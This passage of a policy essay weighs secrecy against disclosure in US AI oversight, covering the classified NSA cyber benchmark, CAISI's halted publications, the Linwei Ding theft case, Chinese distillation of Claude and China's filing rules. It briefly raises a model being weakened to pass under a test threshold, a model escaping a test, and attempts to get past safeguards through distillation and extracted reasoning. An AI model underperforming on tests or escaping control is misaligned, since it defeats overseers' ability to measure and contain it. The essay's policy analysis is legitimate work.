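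Arnold would divide models into three levels of risk. Developers of low-risk models would disclose very little and face no other rules. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test them and publish information about them, but the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Staff would need security clearances, and the government would audit the data centers. Officials would assign a model to a level partly by how well it can plan and make decisions on its own.

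Arnold's evidence comes mainly from an April 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI. It describes attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000, and a way to work out the design of a small model from the power its hardware uses. He also cites the indictment of a Chinese national for an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google.

These are good reasons to protect laboratories from theft but much weaker reasons to classify test results, because a company can secure its weights and still publish how the model performed. None of the attacks Arnold describes depends on a published safety report, so supporters of classified handling need a separate argument for keeping the results secret.

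### What a test result can tell a rival

Aschenbrenner argues for secrecy in his essay with an example from the Second World War. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that it could work in a nuclear reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and got a figure that was too high, probably because his sample was impure. The German program turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. If Fermi had published his figure, German physicists could have noticed the mistake.

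Some historians doubt that the error was decisive, because other German scientists suspected the impurities and officials still considered pure graphite too expensive. But the story shows how a single number can help a rival by revealing which approach works, even without instructions.

Publishing a capability score could also help adversaries. Suppose a developer reports that its unreleased model can discover and exploit flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations. A rival state that doubted such research would learn that it can succeed, and its spies would learn which company to target. Once the developer released the model, criminals with access to it would know what to try.

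The comparison with Fermi works best for unreleased models. After release, customers can test a model themselves, and foreign governments can usually become customers. Keeping the score secret then protects little, and defenders who lack the time or skill to run their own tests lose a warning. A supporter of secrecy could reply that a delay of a few months is still worthwhile if officials use it to fix the most important systems.

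### What US law lets the government classify

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify, among other subjects, scientific and technological matters related to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. A finding that a model can break into power companies would easily fit these categories. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, nor may they classify basic research with no clear connection to national security.

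The bigger obstacle is the order's condition that the government own, produce or control the information. "Control" here means the authority to regulate access to it. If Anthropic tests its own model on its own servers and at its own expense, the government normally doesn't own, produce or control the result. If the NSA runs a similar test on the same model, the government has produced the result and can classify it. The public could therefore read Anthropic's finding in a system card while a nearly identical NSA finding remained secret.

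A company's work can be classified if the company agrees. A developer that builds a system for the military under a classified contract has to follow the contract's secrecy rules. A developer that borrows a classified NSA test would probably have to protect its results as well, because they could reveal what the test measures. Without such an agreement, the government would need a court order to stop a developer from publishing, and courts rarely grant one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked classified history of the Vietnam War.

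Congress has made two exceptions that reach private research, the first of which covers nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Such data is restricted no matter who produced it, even if no official has classified it, so lawyers call it "born secret". In the early 1970s KMS Fusion, a private company in Michigan, needed an agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission to pursue its own research on laser fusion.

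The courts have never fully settled how far this power goes. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress information that a private citizen has worked out independently.

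The nuclear rules already affect AI testing. A company's staff may not see restricted data, so they cannot check a model's answers about bomb design against it. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has helped Anthropic test its models for nuclear risks. Anthropic made the testing public and described a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations that the two had developed together, while the government kept its nuclear knowledge secret.

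The second exception covers patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an application secret if a defense agency finds that publication would harm national security. This applies even to inventors who have never received government money. A secrecy order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. The inventor can ask the government for compensation. An inventor who willfully breaks the order risks two years in prison.

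In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. The government withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested. An AI developer can avoid the risk of such an order by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent, which many would do anyway.

Arnold's classification system would extend something like the nuclear exception to AI, and would almost certainly require a new law. Congress would find it harder to decide what to classify than it did in 1954, because universities, start-ups and foreign companies all work on the methods behind advanced AI, while few people outside governments had a use for data on bomb design. A definition broad enough to cover most of what a rival wants would also make ordinary research a crime.

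### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 avoids the ownership problem by classifying the government's own measurements. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to work with other agencies to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

For a company that takes part, the process would work roughly as follows:

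1. While it is still developing a model, the company asks the government whether the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government runs the benchmark, and the Director of the NSA decides whether the model passes the classified threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model passes, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.
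4. The company and the government choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early and use it to protect important systems.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a model could reach the public later than the figure suggests. The order deals only with hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify, although Arnold would presumably put it in his top level.

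The order also includes help for defenders who never see the scores. It directs officials to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A clearinghouse run with industry is meant to find software flaws and distribute the updates that fix them. This answers the complaint that secrecy leaves defenders unprepared, provided the clearinghouse works quickly and reaches small organizations.

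The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that held details about many models would also become a target, a risk that classified storage reduces but does not remove.

The order ruled out mandatory licensing, and according to the law and policy journal Just Security, the President could not lawfully have imposed it without a statute anyway. Critics reply that companies have little real choice. In June the government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's newest models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the suspension worked as an implicit threat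 to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework on time but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 3 August 2026) reported that the benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026), citing leaks to Axios, instead describes the framework as classified too. It also says that the review applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and that the company's own employees have limited use of a model during the 30 days.

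Reports also differ on what the companies knew. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But according to *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing. Both accounts could be true if the final text differed from the draft. Semafor added that companies left out of the briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to join.

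In September more than 25 organizations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, asked the White House to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown it only to selected companies and had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. The coalition's complaint about competition is awkward for the government because Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information in order to restrain competition, though the coalition would still have to show that officials intended this effect.

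CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out that neither the government nor a company has to publish the outcome of a review or even confirm that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but the public had only his word for this.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on early access for tests like the one on Claude Mythos Preview. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

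At the end of October the government refused to give Protect Democracy any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement in September, after the group sued. According to Bot Mutiny, the group had by then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

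The government cited Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified material, for the seven-page framework. If Constantin's August report was right, officials must have classified the document later or decided that it contained classified details. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a FOIA request, but only one document at a time and with the involvement of the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official. Protect Democracy made its request on 7 August, four days after Constantin's report. A judge could therefore ask when officials classified the framework and who approved the classification.

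The White House had apparently not published the framework by early December 2026. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who carried out the order, lost his job in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor, Kirsten Davies, came from the Defense Department.

### The halt on CAISI's assessments

Cairncross was also among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. Unlike the NSA, CAISI is a civilian body. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It later published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

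The press reported only one specific reason, which was that officials were still putting the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* linked the instruction to growing concern that criminals or terrorists could misuse models such as Mythos. But according to people familiar with the matter in the Hindustan Times report, some officials saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain influence over testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI plans and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she did not explain what harm the published assessments had done.

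Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In his letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he agreed that the NSA had an important role and that foreign theft was a serious risk. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and companies improve their tests, and pointed out that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still let officials withhold dangerous details.

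Representative Ro Khanna of California made a narrower complaint in August. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China's Communist Party. In a letter, he noted that the administration's own AI Action Plan called for CAISI to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and to publish the results where appropriate (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). CAISI had reportedly dropped this subject from its latest evaluations. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary for the specific justification for blocking the reports.

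His letter also shows that the halt was only partial. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. American officials were willing to publish a finding about dangerous hacking ability, at least when the model was Chinese and anyone could already download it. But CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

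A report on a Chinese model's propaganda seems unlikely to expose an American secret. Officials could argue that it would tell the developer which faults to hide, but the developer can easily check how its own model answers questions about Taiwan. The case for secrecy is stronger for American models, because a foreign intelligence service might exploit their weaknesses before the developer fixes them.

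Even there, CAISI's silence has made its work difficult to judge. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the documents OpenAI published alongside GPT-5.6 with those Anthropic published alongside Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found but none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have reported its findings privately. The first explanation is possible because the British institute has almost six times the funding.

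### Secret methods and secret rules

The administration has not published a full defense of its secrecy, but it could make a fairly good one. The NSA knows which kinds of attack work against real networks, partly because it carries out attacks itself. A benchmark based on that knowledge would show a rival what American hackers can do and which weaknesses they rely on. Secrecy also keeps the benchmark's questions out of models' training data.

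Officials could defend the secret threshold in a similar way. Publishing the point at which hacking ability becomes dangerous could reveal what the NSA believes American networks can withstand. A developer that knew the threshold might weaken its model slightly during the test to stay below it. Officials could add that because the scheme is voluntary, no company can be punished under a rule it has never read. Developers can still publish their own results, and the state laws require them to publish summaries.

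This defense is convincing for methods but much less so for rules. The table separates the parts of the scheme.

| Part of the scheme | What a rival could gain from it | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and tools | Knowledge of American hacking methods, and material for training its own models | A few cleared experts who can check the quality of the test |
| Threshold | Some idea of what the NSA considers dangerous | Developers planning a release |
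| Scores of unreleased models | Which company leads, and by how much | The developer, and defenders who must prepare |
| Steps and deadlines of the review | Very little | Developers, their customers and Congress |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Little, if they are general | Companies that want early access |
| Names of trusted partners | A list of organizations to attack | Competitors and anyone checking for favoritism |
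| Legal authority | Nothing obvious | Courts, Congress and the public |

The threshold and the partners' names are the difficult cases. A hacker who knew which companies held an unreleased model could look for the one with the weakest security. But if the names stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials favored their friends. In a hypothetical from the Center for American Progress, a president lets his own party's national committee use a new model before an election and refuses the other party.

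Critics mostly accept the distinction between methods and rules. De Mooy, for example, asks for a public threshold but not for public test methods. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, Protect Democracy asked the court to stop agencies from withholding records that are not classified, a request that would not affect a properly classified benchmark. The two sides therefore disagree more about the seven-page framework than about the NSA's test questions.

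The reply that the framework binds nobody holds only if companies are free to ignore it. If a company expects the government to suspend its model for refusing a review, the framework works much like a licensing rule, and the company needs to know what the framework requires. Officials could also keep the classified material in an annex and publish the rest, as governments often do with security policies.

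The administration has published the rules of another voluntary scheme, an accord on internal controls and outside audits that six companies signed with the White House in September. The White House announced the deadlines after a meeting on 3 December, so anyone can now check whether the companies meet them. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

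## What a foreign intelligence service could learn from mandated disclosures

Officials who keep capability scores secret assume that a foreign intelligence service would learn something from the scores that it couldn't easily find elsewhere. The marginal intelligence value of a disclosure is what it adds to what a foreign service already knows or could easily find out. Even a fact that matters a great deal to a rival has almost no marginal value if the rival already knows it.

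A disclosure is worth roughly no more to a foreign intelligence service than the money, time and risk of getting the same information from its next-best source. If a service could learn the size of an American data center by buying satellite pictures for $20,000, publishing the size saves it about $20,000 and perhaps a few weeks. If the only other way to learn something is to recruit an employee, publication could save years of work and the risk of arrest. RAND, a research institute, applied similar reasoning to public map data after 9/11.

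Reliability also makes a disclosure more useful to a foreign analyst. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the analyst, like the public, can trust a Californian transparency report more than a rumor on social media.

### Estimating training compute from outside

No law makes developers publish a model's training compute, so readers can infer at most from a disclosure under California's law that the model's training probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. A foreign service could often work this out itself by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the training run in seconds.

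Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. This is the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization for 90 days, the total is:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The manufacturer publishes the chip's speed. The number of chips is harder to find, but a cluster this large is difficult to hide. Each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a site drawing 140 megawatts probably holds about 100,000 of them. Grid applications, satellite pictures of the cooling equipment and records of chip purchases all give separate estimates. The outsider has to guess the utilization and the length of the run, but wrong guesses often don't change the conclusion about whether the run passed 10²⁶ operations.

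| Chips used | Utilization | Days | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 50% | 120 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 30% | 60 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 50,000 | 40% | 90 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 50,000 | 30% | 60 | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |

Only the last row, where every guess was too high, falls below the threshold. What readers can infer from California's law therefore adds very little for a model trained on a cluster like this.

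A foreign intelligence service could learn more from an exact figure for training compute than from an outside estimate. Suppose two developers' models get similar test scores, and the companies must disclose that one model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the other 10²⁶. The service could infer that the second company has better training methods or data, and tell its spies to concentrate on that company. Outside estimates that can be wrong by a factor of three would not reliably show the difference. This is a fairly good argument against publishing exact figures, though lawmakers could address it by asking for a broad range.

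The estimate could be too high if the developer used the cluster for several experiments or for serving customers, rather than for one training run. It could be too low if the developer trained across several sites or used 8-bit arithmetic, which can roughly double a chip's speed. Even a correct figure would not reveal the quality of the data or how well the model works.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek allegedly obtained by copying American models. Intelligence agencies evidently read their rivals' technical reports, and a published figure can mislead them.

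### Scores, security, incidents and internal use

A foreign intelligence service has much less to gain from a model's evaluation scores once foreign customers can use the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, and a company that can do this has little need for a summary of test results.

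Under SB 53, even a release to a few trusted partners can trigger the duty to publish a transparency report. Foreign services can't test such a model, so the report may be their best source on what it can do. If any mandated summary of results needs redaction or delay, it is probably the one for a limited release.

A general description of how a company protects its model weights is of little use to a spy. The name of a security product would be more useful, because an attacker could look for flaws in that product before approaching the company. But job advertisements, employees' online profiles and suppliers' marketing often contain such names, so the attacker may not need a safety framework to find them. An admission in the framework that the company's defenses could not stop a state would be more useful than either, because it would help a foreign service decide where to send its best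 hackers.

The value of an incident report to a foreign intelligence service depends on who caused the incident. If a model escaped from a test, the service might learn of a weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed, although it could also learn this from the victim or the press. If the service itself had stolen the model's weights, it would learn from a public report that the developer had noticed, which would be valuable because it would have few other ways to find out. It could then destroy evidence or warn its source inside the company. The state laws avoid most of this problem by keeping individual reports confidential, although the anonymized annual information might still identify the company.

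A foreign intelligence service would probably be most interested in how developers use their models internally. It could learn that a company has an unreleased model much better than its public ones, or that AI already does much of the company's research. Interviews with executives and gossip among engineers give some idea of this, but less than a full risk assessment would. California keeps even the summaries of those assessments confidential, so the service would need to steal them from the Office of Emergency Services or the company.

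### One evaluation, line by line

The AI Security Institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case for what a foreign intelligence service could learn from a published assessment. No law required the Institute to publish it, and it contains more detail than SB 53 requires of a developer. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so foreign services could not simply test it themselves. The table sorts the evaluation's main contents by their use to such a service.

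| Content | Possible use to a foreign service | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to install updates, control access and keep logs | None; it is standard security advice | Harmless |
| The best models could barely do beginner tasks two years earlier | None; anyone could test the old models | Harmless |
| The model solves 73% of expert-level hacking exercises | Indicates how far Anthropic has got | Useful in combination |
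| It completes 22 of 32 steps of the simulated attack on average; the next-best model completes 16 | Shows the size of the lead over other tested models | Useful in combination |
| It got stuck on the simulation of industrial control systems, in the part covering ordinary office computers | Suggests a limit of the model, with a warning that the result is inconclusive | Useful in combination |
| The test networks had no active defenders | Suggests that weakly defended networks are the easier targets | Harmless, because attackers know this |
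| Future tests will include monitoring and real-time response | Shows what the Institute had not yet measured | Useful in combination |
| Results keep improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt | Suggests that an attacker should spend more on each attempt | Useful alone, though easy to discover |

The last row is the most interesting. A larger token budget gives the model more time to work on the attack and costs more money. Drew Breunig concluded from the evaluation that defenders must spend more tokens looking for flaws in their systems than attackers will spend exploiting them (reported in Willison, 2026). An attacker can apply this lesson to any capable model without knowing anything else about Mythos Preview. But an attacker could also learn it by letting a model run for longer, and the Institute had already published a separate post on the subject. Breunig's conclusion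 also shows how defenders could use the same information to set a budget.

Some of the contents went out of date quickly. A foreign analyst who concluded in April that the model could not complete the industrial simulation would have been wrong a month later, when *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. By June, there was enough public evidence for Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) to compare the model with its competitors. It noted skeptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks.

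The evaluation doesn't include the prompts, the software flaws the model exploited or anything about how Anthropic trained it. A reader could not use it to build a similar model or break into a network. It does refer to a separate paper that describes the test network more fully, which might help a foreign developer build its own version.

Most of what SB 53 requires developers to publish is less revealing than this. A model's release date, languages and intended uses are harmless because customers see them anyway. A developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities are useful mainly in combination with its test results. The same is true of its account of how it works with outside testers, since spies could also target a tester with early access. Developers would rarely have to publish anything useful on its own, and they could redact it on security grounds.

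Companies sometimes disclose more than the law would require. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes in general terms how people obtained its models' private reasoning. In it, Anthropic also acknowledges that its biological safeguards deliberately focus on known weapons with catastrophic potential, so some research on new toxins went largely unhindered. That disclosure alone could help someone looking for gaps in the safeguards. Anthropic said it published the report to help other developers spot similar activity and to give governments a clearer picture of the threats.

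### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved an employee who copied files. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and U.S. permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

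The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and claimed "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". No AI transparency law requires a developer to publish anything like these designs. Somebody who learned from a transparency report that Google had trained a large model would still have needed the files to replicate the platform.

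According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's badge at Google to make it look as if he was in the office while he was promoting his company in China. Better monitoring of uploads and badges might have stopped him, but withholding safety documents from the public would not have.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found insufficient evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage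 ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

Arnold used the case to argue for secrecy. It is still good evidence that an insider can take valuable designs out of an AI company, but after Chhabria's ruling it is much weaker evidence that a government directed the theft.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on the start-up investor MiraclePlus, three companies linked to it, and Zhisuan. The department accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan its first funding, but MiraclePlus denies this in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI did not come from stolen trade secrets.

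### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that secretly distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

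Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies usually reached it through resellers, which American agencies call "transfer stations". These resellers set up thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. The companies sent questions through many accounts at once and collected the answers. They especially wanted reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem, because a model trained on them can learn the method as well as the result. Some companies also bought saved conversations from resellers.

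In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed their own customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers.

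The NSA, CISA and the FBI made similar accusations in their September advisory and named six companies. They concluded that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said distillation is common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

Outsiders should treat the details with some caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. The agencies also give dates that don't quite fit. They write that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That mistake doesn't make the main accusation false, and both Anthropic and the agencies describe copying on a very large scale.

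None of this copying required a safety framework or a transparency report. The companies got the information from the model itself, which they needed access to. According to Anthropic's September report, five months after the AI Security Institute had publicized Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill that model or Mythos 5. Neither was available to the general public. By contrast, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract the hacking ability of Fable, a publicly available model, but found Fable's defenses too difficult and switched to an older model. The publicity around Mythos Preview may well have made rivals want the model, but they couldn't copy it without access.

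Neither the Ding case nor the published accounts of distillation include a leak traced to a mandated disclosure. Arnold, too, worries about routes other than disclosure, namely Chinese hardware, human spies and intercepted signals. The Ding case is weak evidence, however, because Ding took the files years before SB 53 existed. Distillation is a slightly better test because it continued during the law's first year, but a year is a short time.

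### Facts that become useful together

The best argument against this reassuring record is that an intelligence service seldom relies on one document. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, seemingly insignificant facts can become significant when combined. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts this but points out that the theory usually appears in court as an argument rather than as a description. The Supreme Court put the government's case well in *CIA v. Sims*, quoted in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broader view.

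Suppose a framework names the outside organization that tests a developer's unreleased models. The organization's website lists its staff, and a conference program shows that one of them will soon travel abroad. Although each fact is harmless on its own, together they let a foreign service identify someone who may have access to an unreleased model and learn where that person will be. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside testers but not to name the testers' employees, so a careful developer could leave out the detail that would make this identification possible.

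Combining facts takes less work with AI, so a fact that was safe in 2020 because nobody would spend a week connecting it to others may not be safe now. Anthropic's September report describes a hacking group, with methods resembling those of Russian state espionage, that used AI to collect public information and build lists of people to target with fraudulent emails, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The case shows public information helping espionage, although Anthropic does not link it to any AI transparency law.

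The theory's weakness is that an official can use it to withhold almost anything, since any fact might combine with another that the official can't disclose. The law student David Pozen argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. The theory is also hard for outsiders to check. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), available on Justia, the court found that the FBI had not sufficiently explained how it handled a request for its records on the theory. Judge Williams recounted in an opinion in the case that the FBI had once run a test called Operation Mosaic, involving seemingly innocuous records released under FOIA.

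A fairer use of the theory would require officials to explain, at least to a judge or another cleared reviewer, which other facts a rival needs, what the rival would learn from the combination, and whether removing this one fact would prevent it. An exact compute figure might pass this test, because it could show which of two companies has better methods, but the deadlines of a government review almost certainly would not.

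Disclosures can also reveal when a developer expects to reach a new capability. California requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. If a developer suddenly added rules for models that can carry out cyberattacks without human help, a rival might guess that it was close to having such a model. News reports and interviews with executives often give similar hints, but a legal document is more reliable. The developer can reduce this risk by writing such rules well before it needs them, which would also be better for safety.

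Disclosing weak points is a harder problem, because the people who need to fix a weakness are often numerous and hard to reach in private. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI listed patterns of use for American companies to look for and recommended subtly worsening the answers given to suspected copiers. The agencies marked the advisory for unrestricted distribution, so Chinese companies can read it and adapt. The agencies evidently decided that warning every American developer was worth that risk.

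A foreign service may make good use of a disclosure without anyone noticing. Ding uploaded confidential files from Google's network for about a year and still worked there in December 2023. An analyst who downloads a public document leaves far less evidence. The lack of known cases could therefore mean either that mandated disclosures are useless to spies or that spies use them undetected.

Some of this is measurable. Anthropic could see MiniMax's traffic move to a new model within a day, so it could also check whether suspicious accounts change their questions after an evaluation or transparency report draws attention to a particular ability. This would be difficult with reports published on the same day as the model, because the release itself attracts traffic. Evaluations published weeks later would provide clearer evidence, but only about companies that copy models, not about a spy choosing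 whom to recruit.

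## Whether disclosure is one-sided when China discloses less

Asymmetric transparency means that one state's institutions reveal much more than a rival's. Even a disclosure that helps a foreign intelligence service only a little may not be worthwhile if that service's government reveals nothing in return.

An analyst in Beijing can read California's transparency reports, the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, senators' letters about CAISI and press accounts of private White House briefings. American courts and journalists gather much of the information the analyst needs, while Chinese courts and newspapers provide far less to an American analyst. Chinese security officials evidently follow the American debate. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according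 to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

This worry predates AI. The political scientist Quincy Wright argued that open debate exposes a democracy's divisions, while an autocracy can hide its own. He concluded that "democracies pitted against autocracies are at a disadvantage", in a passage quoted in Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*. Wright was writing about threats of war, but in a technology race the more secretive state could also learn which approaches work and how far ahead its rival is, without revealing its own progress. Each American disclosure might do little harm, but the harm would add up if China never disclosed anything itself.

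The objection assumes that China reveals very little. This is mostly true of the Chinese government but much less true of Chinese AI companies.

### What China requires and who sees it

China has required companies to file information about recommendation algorithms since 2022, and it extended the duty to public generative AI services in 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes the names of approved services and short descriptions of registered algorithms, but not the security assessments.

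These assessments are fairly demanding, but they mostly address a different kind of risk from the one in SB 53. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and violations of people's legal rights. A company could pass without testing whether its model can take over a corporate network. The 2023 rules also exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

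Chinese regulators can learn about incidents quickly. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the country's AI rules, most network operators must report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents. Under a separate Chinese guide for generative AI services, companies should report a serious incident immediately if it affects more than 10,000 users or happens five times in a day. Serious incidents under the guide include large data leaks and grave violations of "core socialist values".

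The regulator also enforces the filing rules. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unregistered models. By June, websites and AI platforms supervised by Shanghai's regulator had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules, according to Mondaq.

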